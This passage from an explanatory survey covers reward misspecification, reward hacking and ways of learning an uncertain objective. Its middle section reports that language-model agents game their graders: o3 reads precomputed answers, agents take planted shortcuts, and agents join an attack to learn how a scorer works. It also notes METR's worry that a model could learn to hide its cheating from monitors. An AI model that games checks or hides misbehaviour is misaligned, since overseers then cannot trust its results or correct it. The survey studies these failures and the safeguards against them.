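The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list. As the slope of the true reward gradually turns, two policies on the list tie just before they change places, and a tie doesn't count as a reversal. A reward of 0 for parking and 4 for both cautious and fast driving is unhackable in this sense, if the car can't mix the three policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this part of the theorem by adding that the points on the map must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so every non-trivial proxy either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

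Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It doesn't distinguish a small loss, such as the 0.06 points in the driving example, from a catastrophic one. It also takes into account excellent policies with low proxy scores, which a search is unlikely to find. A hackable reward makes hacking possible, but the theorem doesn't show how likely it is.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. If the reference is cautious driving, a proxy that scores a crash at −49 is not hackable, because the car drives fast and earns 4 instead of 3.1. The reward that omits injuries is hackable, because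 fast driving is truly worth −1. This definition seems closer to what designers worry about.

### Incentives for people

Employers face the same problem. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If teachers earn more for higher test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others, so a small bonus or a fixed wage may work better for the employer, even if it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

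Another economist, George Baker, described the distortion in a measure as an angle. Suppose a taxi driver puts effort a₁ into speed and a₂ into safety:

value to the company = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

Let θ be the angle between the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). Effort of a on either task costs the driver a²/2, and the company pays a bonus of b per point of measured performance, so the driver chooses efforts of bg₁ and bg₂. With the best choice of b, the combined gain to the company and driver is cos²θ times what it would be under a perfect measure.

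Suppose a unit of effort on either speed or safety is worth 1 to the company, but the company measures only speed. The arrows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The driver puts b into speed and nothing into safety, so value minus cost is b − b²/2, which is at most 0.5. With a measure that counted both tasks equally, the maximum would be 1. If the company switched to passenger ratings that rose by 3 for each unit of speed and 1 for each unit of safety, the angle would shrink to about 27 degrees and the maximum would be 0.8. If the angle were 90 degrees, the best bonus would be zero.

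The tasks in this example don't compete for the driver's effort. If they did, as in Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, a bonus for speed could also reduce the care the driver would have taken without being paid for it.

Baker's angle resembles the difference between the slopes in the unhackability theorem. Under the theorem, any difference in direction allows some harm, whereas under Baker's formula a small difference causes little loss, since cos²θ is 0.97 at 10 degrees. But the formula depends on extra effort becoming harder for the driver, which limits how much effort the driver makes. A trained agent has no such limit unless its designer builds one in.

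### Sudden failures as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one covered only part of the road. They then trained agents with larger and larger neural networks on each proxy.

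In five of the nine cases, stronger agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of these the fall was sudden. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road, where the agent was meant to shorten journeys but was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed it a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway moved faster, but the people on the slip road were stuck. This change would have been hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

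Pan and colleagues also found hacking where the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated. Correlation was still informative, since the most closely correlated pairs showed no hacking and the only negatively correlated pair, the slip road, had one of the worst failures. The insulin result is a less convincing example of misalignment. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the "true" reward was the cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford it. A richer patient might have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

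The researchers tested whether programs could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. None did so reliably. On at least one task, each program ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### How often do language models hack?

Unlike early agents, which could not identify what their designers wanted, language models often can, but they still exploit flaws in the measure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it wrote one that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated. The testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On another task,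 telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks and about 30 per cent on another. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the second collection. METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores in such tests, so the cheating is evidence of behaviour learned in training.

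Later studies found an even wider range. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that they could exploit, for example by copying answers from a file meant for the grader. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3.

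In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in each of three data-analysis tasks and found hacking in 57 per cent of runs by seven agents. Rates ranged from 21 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often made no recorded attempt at the task, to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past values instead of learning a rule that would work for new ones. Doing so raised the public score, but performance collapsed on a hidden test with new users or devices.

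In half of the runs, the agent's only instruction was to improve the public score, and a human analyst might reasonably have used the same shortcut. But the rate of shortcut use was still 54 per cent when the instructions warned against such methods, compared with 60 per cent when they didn't.

These rates don't give a stable ranking of models. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few hacks with many honest wins, but in the study by Prasad and colleagues they hacked in 50 and 69 per cent of runs, respectively. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling rates from different tests or using them to infer that larger models hack more.

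How a model is trained seems to matter more than its general ability. On the standard versions of Thaman's tasks, Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and never hacked. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6 per cent of runs, against 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model mainly by reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. One of its eight settings was a customer service chatbot that could avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. The rate of hacking rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of this increase may reflect ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

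### Are rough measures workable?

One view is that designers can accept imperfect measures if they watch for failures and correct them. Thaman's results support this. Hiding the grader's files, checking each step and protecting the scoring code reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, with almost no change in how many tasks the models completed. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledged in 2022 that careful developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

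Krakovna and colleagues argue the opposing view, that slight mistakes in the specification matter more as agents improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. METR also warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests instead using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring function.

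Hacking already makes some measurements of ability hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task could take a human before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR was partly reassured by how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it.

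The evidence shows that a flaw can stay harmless until an agent is able to exploit it, so a good record with a weaker agent is poor evidence about a stronger one. It doesn't show that hacking becomes more frequent with every gain in ability. How often agents hack is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. In 2025, METR considered most of the cheating it had seen fairly benign. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August and summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

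Monitoring and revision therefore seem adequate where someone can spot a failure and fix the measure before it causes much harm. A city that notices the stopped cars on the slip road can start measuring journey times. But changing the crash score after a fatal crash can't undo the crash, which is one reason to look for safeguards that make the agent itself cautious when its objective may be wrong.

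A designer can also keep a second measure that the agent never optimises. In the regression tasks of Prasad and colleagues, the typical gap in prediction error between the public and hidden tests was about 1.0 for runs the judges labelled as hacking and 0.01 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden results, so the gap isn't independent proof that their labels were right, but it shows how clearly a hidden test can expose a false gain. This protection weakens if the designer keeps training new agents until one does well on the hidden test too, because the search then begins to favour agents that benefit from that test's errors.

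## What should an agent do when it is unsure of its objective?

Most agents treat their reward function as the definition of success, so nothing in their design makes them hesitate when it is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly, driving on dirt rather than grass where possible. She doesn't expect the robot to meet lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

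### Working back from the written reward

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind. If the true reward is r*, the chance that a designer writes the reward r̃ is

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the expected return, measured by r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the designer's setting, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 she writes one at random, and at a high β she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward:

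P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*) × P(r*)

P(r*) is the prior, which is the probability that the agent gives to r* before it takes the written reward into account.

Suppose Alice's reward gives 10 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. Lava scores 0 by default. Her test map has a route over four squares of dirt, worth 10 − 4 = 6. It also has a shortcut over two squares of grass, worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot takes the dirt route.

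Suppose two candidates for the true reward differ only over lava. A square of lava is worth −20 under the first and 20 under the second. The robot can't rule out the second because it has never encountered lava and can't tell it from gold. Alice's map has no lava, so the robot's behaviour there is worth 6 under both candidates. Any other reward she could have written would also have done equally well under both. Her written reward therefore doesn't favour either candidate, and if they started out equally likely, they still are. Similarly, if the designer in the driving example had tested the car only on clear roads, the car couldn't infer how bad a crash is from the score of −50 for a crash.

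The robot does learn about grass, because Alice's choice of reward is good evidence that she dislikes it. Suppose a third candidate gives grass the same penalty as dirt, so that the shortcut is worth 8. For simplicity, assume that Alice could have written only two rewards, one leading to the dirt route and one to the shortcut. With β = 1, the chance that she writes the first is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88 if the penalty for grass is 3, but e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁸) = 0.12 if it is 1.

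In realistic problems the denominator covers every reward the designer might have written, and a planning problem must be solved for each one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One of them treats the robot's behaviour on the test map as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations.

### Why averaging is not enough

On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut over one square of dirt and one of lava, or go round over four squares of dirt.

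| Route | Lava costs 20 | Lava earns 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −11 | 29 | 9 | −11 |
| Way round | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that maximises its average return over the candidate rewards drives through the lava. This average ranks plans exactly as the mean of the rewards does, and the mean reward for lava is 0, the same as in Alice's original function. The robot therefore treats lava as harmless even though it is uncertain about lava's reward. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst candidate, so the robot goes around the lava. Using CVaR over the candidates would be a milder form of the same caution.

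Worst-case planning depends on the zero point of each candidate's rewards, which can't be inferred from Alice's written reward, just as it couldn't be inferred from comparisons for groups of people. If someone added 40 to every return under the first candidate, the worst cases would become 29 for the shortcut and 6 for the way round, and the robot would drive into the lava. To prevent this, the designer must give some reference behaviour the same score under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several references, and the robot's usual behaviour on the training map worked best in a preliminary comparison. If the familiar dirt route scores 0 under both candidates, the shortcut scores −17 or 23, and the robot goes round whatever constants are added to the original returns. The candidates also need a common unit, as Boutilier's warning about rescaled utilities showed. Minimax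 regret also cancels the constants, but here it chooses the shortcut through the lava, because going round could miss a gain of 23, while the shortcut could lose only 17.

In the experiments, training maps contained no lava and 5 per cent of the squares on test maps were lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In one version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot that used the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method still worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and nothing marked lava as a separate category. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The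 researchers drew some of the written rewards at random and set the others themselves, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, it will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

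### Learning the objective while working

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a setting in which a robot that is unsure of its objective can learn about it from a person. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over the possible values of θ and learns more by watching what the person does. Researchers now call this setting an assistance game.

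Because the robot's score depends on the true θ, it benefits from learning θ when doing so is worth the effort, and it gains nothing by misleading the person into giving a good rating. The person also has a reason to help the robot learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that people in such a game may choose actions partly to teach, and that a good assistant interprets those actions with that in mind. Computing an exact plan for this is still too slow for an agent that has to respond in real time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly and both learn.

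Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, mostly with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Under a standard learning algorithm, the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The paper's algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A simulated player working alone finished 71 per cent of a house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 80 per cent and the player needed only 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. Once, after the assistant built the walls too high, the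 player broke a single extra block and the assistant removed the rest.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose the robot at the edge of the lava can ask Alice whether lava is valuable, but loses 1 point for the delay. Let p be the probability that lava is valuable. If the robot doesn't ask, the shortcut earns 29p − 11(1 − p) points on average and the way round earns 6. If it asks and Alice answers truthfully, it takes the shortcut if lava is valuable and goes round if it isn't, which earns 29p + 6(1 − p) − 1 points on average.

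- At p = 0.5, asking is worth 16.5, against 9 for the better of the two routes.
- At p = 0.02, asking is worth 5.5, against 6 for going round.

Asking is worthwhile when p is between about 4 and 94 per cent. Outside that range, the answer is too unlikely to change what the robot does. Unreliable answers are worth less. If Alice is right only 80 per cent of the time, asking at p = 0.5 is worth 12.5.

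This calculation has to use averages. A robot that plans only for the worst case would never ask, because in the worst case Alice replies that lava is harmful and the robot has wasted a point by asking. So a designer who wants an agent to be careful and also ask good questions needs separate rules for choosing plans and choosing questions.

### Do language models ask?

Language-model agents face the same problem when someone gives them incomplete instructions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks in office work, code repair and the use of software tools. They started with tasks that current models could at least partly complete and deleted one or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. In some runs, agents could question a simulated user, who answered only about the missing information. The table shows how often agents succeeded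 at least once in three attempts at the tool-use tasks.

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

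The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro's gain. The scores of 100 per cent reflect the researchers' choice to keep only tasks that three of these models had solved. The size of the fall also depends on their selection, because agents had consistently failed half of the incomplete versions in trials.

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for most models, but models differed in when they asked. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. The other three models tested on this task asked in at most 12 per cent of runs and gained at most 4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 also asked many unnecessary questions, and on the tool-use and office tasks it gained less per question than almost any other model.

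Agents ask fewer questions when told that questions would burden the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described the user as ready to answer, but 124 when they described a busy executive. With fewer than half as many questions, it kept about two thirds of the gain in partial progress, which suggests that it dropped the less useful ones first.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared vague instructions with missing ones in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks and ran five models, each with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context). A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and met all the original constraints, including any omitted from the instructions.

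| Instructions | Success | Runs that asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This is generous because it assumes the agent got a full answer and leaves out any rules it had already broken.

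A missing goal did more damage than a vague one, but agents noticed it more often, so the estimate for when agents get answers is higher for missing goals. Pu and colleagues similarly found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent to handle than a deleted detail, because the agent guessed confidently and carried on.

Missing constraints were the worst case. Agents finished 77.5 per cent of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke at least one original rule every time. The violations are partly a product of the design. In a scheduling task, for example, the version without the ban on opening protected files also told agents to use any validation material that looked useful, so an agent could break the rule by following its instructions. The low rate of questions is still informative. A task with a missing rule looks complete, just as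 nothing on Alice's map showed that lava was missing, so an agent can proceed without asking, which it can't do when the goal is missing.

The harness, which is the software around the model, mattered as much as the model itself. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

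### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

When an agent has nobody to ask, it can use a quantiliser, a cautious alternative to a maximiser that requires no list of candidate rewards. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those of human traders, ranks them by the written objective, and picks at random from the best fraction q.

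The method limits the harm that the objective leaves out. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If human drivers crash on one trip in a million, a car that picks from the best 1 per cent of human driving plans crashes on at most one trip in 10,000. That guarantee still allows the car to crash a hundred times as often as the people it copies.

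The search in the previous section, where one policy in 1,000 had a score 10 points too high, shows what the designer gets in return:

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a faulty score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | about 0 |

A moderate fraction does better than the search through 10,000 policies, which reached only 1.5. Trying 100 policies and keeping the best gives about the same result as q = 1 per cent, because in both cases no policy can become more than 100 times as likely as it was.

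*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents that observe a false reward in some situations. A quantilising agent may give up a lot of observed reward, but it often earns more true reward than an ordinary learner. Its performance guarantee can be much weaker if it must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding places.

Quantilisation reliably limits harm only if the ordinary actions are safe and the agent chooses whole plans. If the agent instead picks from the best 10 per cent separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be in ordinary behaviour, which makes the limit on harm too loose to be useful.

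### If the true objective is not among the candidates

Inverse reward design and assistance games can only find an objective that the designer included among the possibilities. Suppose Alice's candidates give a square of lava a reward of −2 or +2, when the true reward is −20. The shortcut is then worth 7 or 11, both more than the 6 for avoiding the lava, so the robot crosses it. Worst-case planning doesn't prevent this, and the robot has no reason to ask Alice which candidate is right, because neither answer would change its route. The candidates can also have the wrong form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and note that if the features were colour values, probably no such sum would come close to what Alice wants.

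The designer can widen the range of candidate objectives, but this can make the robot too cautious. If lava might carry a penalty of 1,000, then so might gravel, and a robot that plans for the worst will soon stop moving. Letting the robot ask questions helps, because the answers are more valuable when the range is wide. Quantilisation doesn't need candidate objectives, but it does need a safe distribution to start from.

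Another objection, which also applies to elicitation, is that the result depends on the designer's choice of prior and response model (the assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want). For example, at β = 1, Alice's reward made it about seven times as likely that grass costs 3 as that it costs 1, but at β = 5 the ratio is about 22,000. If Alice had made a mistake about grass, the robot with β = 5 would be almost certain that she meant it. The formula also assumes that designers' errors are independent, but a designer who forgets one hazard may forget others for the same reason. Assistance games depend on a response model too, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant with a wrong model of how people communicate may work badly with real people.

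The earlier reply also applies here, since developers can test a response model against people's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human players, and the most useful one combined imitation of people with planning. The prior is harder to test, but it requires less knowledge from the designer than a finished reward does. Alice only has to accept that something absent from her map could matter a great deal, even if she doesn't know the score for lava. Many designers could make that judgement correctly, although the robot that crossed the lava at a supposed penalty of 2 shows that they could still get it wrong.

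## What can be learned about behaviour when the criterion is ambiguous?

Every method for learning an objective from people assumes some link between what they want and what they do. An observer who can't take that link for granted has a harder problem. Suppose someone watches a driver who always chooses the cautious policy in the driving table, and asks what the driver is maximising. At least four answers fit:

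- The driver maximises expected return but scores a crash at −100 instead of −50.
- The driver uses the table's scores and maximises CVaR over the worst half of trips.
- The driver uses the table's scores and minimises the largest regret.
- The driver maximises expected return with the table's scores but believes that one road in five is obstructed, when the truth is one in ten.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. Watching a driver in other conditions can remove more of the ambiguity. A driver who maximises expected return and scores a crash at −100 starts to drive fast once the chance of an obstruction falls below about 6 per cent, but one who minimises the largest regret ignores that chance and stays cautious.

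But further watching may never separate a goal from a mistake. Compare a driver who uses the table's scores but doubles every risk with one who judges risks correctly but has different scores:

| | Doubles every risk | Judges risks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, road obstructed | −50 | −110 |
| Cautious, road obstructed | −5 | −14 |

The other scores are the same for both drivers. If the true chance of an obstruction is p, both value fast driving at 10 − 120p, cautious driving at 4 − 18p and parking at 0, so they make the same choices whenever p is 50 per cent or less. But if 8 per cent of roads are obstructed, someone building a car that judges risks correctly should make it drive fast for the first driver and cautiously for the second.

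### Goals and flaws in planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every R, because some planner always turns that reward into the observed policy.

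Three pairs fit every policy. Applied to the cautious driver, they are:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and drives cautiously anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the driver takes, 0 for any other | Wants only to do exactly what they do |
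| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the driver takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do and always does what they dislike most |

The three pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so more data wouldn't help. An agent trying to serve the driver can't avoid the problem by hedging either. They cite a result from research on corrupted rewards that, for any policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible.

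### Why simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

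An account that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must also specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first half of this argument is a proof that assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write, but someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. The claim that reasonable accounts are longer is a conjecture with informal support. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and some people changed their minds about which choice in Allais's gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

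Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely and plans well would drive the same way as one who wants to crash and plans as badly as possible.

### Which added assumptions might help?

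People infer each other's goals and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These beliefs can't come from observation alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption works badly for systematic errors, because a mistake that someone keeps making looks like a preference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers can improve on it by adding known biases to the planner by hand or by learning the planner from data.

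One way to learn the planner is to study cases in which the reward is already known. In the delivery-van study in the section on elicitation, the researchers told participants what every outcome was worth, so the participants' choices gave information about how they planned. Using that information elsewhere requires assuming that people plan the same way when they pursue their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann mention another way, which doesn't need known rewards. A program starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour, assuming that the true planner is close to that starting point. The observer could also ask the driver how many roads are obstructed. An answer of one in five would favour the account in which the driver overestimates the risk, provided that people act on the beliefs they report. That assumption about the planner seems sensible,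 but it doesn't come from observing the driving.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

Any assumed planner will be slightly wrong, so it matters how far a slight error can move the inferred reward from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this difference with a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 (both rewards rank policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order).

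They first consider a person whose behaviour differs slightly from what the assumed planner would produce. For any planner that changes its behaviour smoothly as the reward changes, they prove that no limit below 1 can be guaranteed for the error, however small the difference in behaviour. One reason is that opposite rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose someone chooses between two options according to the standard formula for noisy choices. If the left option is better by 0.001 points, the person chooses it 50.025 per cent of the time. If it is worse by 0.001 points, the person chooses it 49.975 per cent of the time.

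An error about what the person believes can also do great damage. Suppose the observer's program infers a reward that includes an extra 1,000 points for fast driving on a clear road and an extra penalty of 9,000 for fast driving on an obstructed one. If the driver thinks exactly 10 per cent of roads are obstructed, as the program assumes, the extra terms average 900 − 900 = 0 and have no effect on the choice. If the driver actually thinks the figure is 10.1 per cent, they average 899 − 909 = −10, which makes fast driving the worst of the three policies. Skalse and Abate prove that any error of this kind, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of any error about the person's discount factor, because shaping terms that cancel at one discount factor don't cancel at another.

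An error about how noisy a person's choices are does no harm if the reward can take any scale, because the error changes only that scale. Someone choosing between options worth 10 and 8 behaves exactly like someone half as noisy choosing between options worth 5 and 4. The assumed noise did matter in the example of Alice's lava map, because the robot chose from a short list of rewards whose scale was already fixed.

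These are worst cases, and they don't show that typical errors are large. A designer could exclude extreme rewards, such as the one with a 9,000-point penalty, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but must avoid excluding the true reward. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so real errors in the discount factor may not be tiny. They advise using inferred rewards cautiously and combining them with other sources of information.

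### What do honeybees maximise?

Biologists have had some success with the same question, because they can control what an animal faces and measure much of what it gains and spends. A honeybee that is collecting nectar often flies home before her crop, the pouch she carries it in, is full, even when the flowers aren't running out. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, compared two criteria that might explain this:

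rate = (G − C)/T

efficiency = (G − C)/C

G is the energy in the nectar, C is the energy the bee spends, and T is the length of the whole trip, including time in the hive. Flying takes more energy with a heavier load, so both criteria sometimes favour leaving early, but efficiency favours it much more strongly.

The researchers trained 12 marked bees to visit a feeder 30 metres from the hive. The feeder had three artificial flowers, which they refilled after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long each bee had to fly between flowers, from about 4 seconds for one bee to about 50 for another. With 20-second flights, a bee that maximises rate should visit 55 flowers, roughly enough to fill its crop, while a bee that maximises efficiency should visit only 19.

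The bees' loads were close to the efficiency model's predictions and far from the rate model's. The loads did not differ significantly from the efficiency predictions, but with only 12 bees this is weak evidence that the model was exactly right, and it fitted less well for long flights between flowers. It still clearly fitted better than the rate model. The researchers had taken their figures for energy use from earlier studies, and efficiency remained the better fit when they doubled or halved those figures.

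They also had a reason to expect this result. Flying seems to wear a worker out, so she may be able to spend only a fixed amount of energy on flight in her lifetime. The total she brings home would then be her efficiency multiplied by that amount, and hurrying wouldn't increase it.

A model can fit the data well and still rest on a false assumption. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees carrying the same weight used more energy when the food source was richer. If motivation rather than weight determines how much energy a bee uses, a smaller load doesn't make it more efficient in the way the model requires. Josué Núñez proposed another explanation for partial loads in 1982, which is that bees return early to exchange information about food.

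### What do people minimise when they reach?

Models of human movement usually assume that people minimise the average squared error. This is hard to test when errors are symmetrical, because people would centre their errors on the target under nearly every sensible criterion. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert solved this problem in 2004 by making the errors asymmetrical.

Suppose a device pushes each shot to the right by 0 cm with probability 0.4, by 1 cm with probability 0.3 and by 5 cm with probability 0.3. The best correction depends on the criterion:

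| Criterion | Best aim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared error | 1.8 cm to the left | Cancels the mean push |
| Smallest absolute error | 1 cm to the left | Cancels the median push |
| Most direct hits | Straight at the target | Cancels the most common push |

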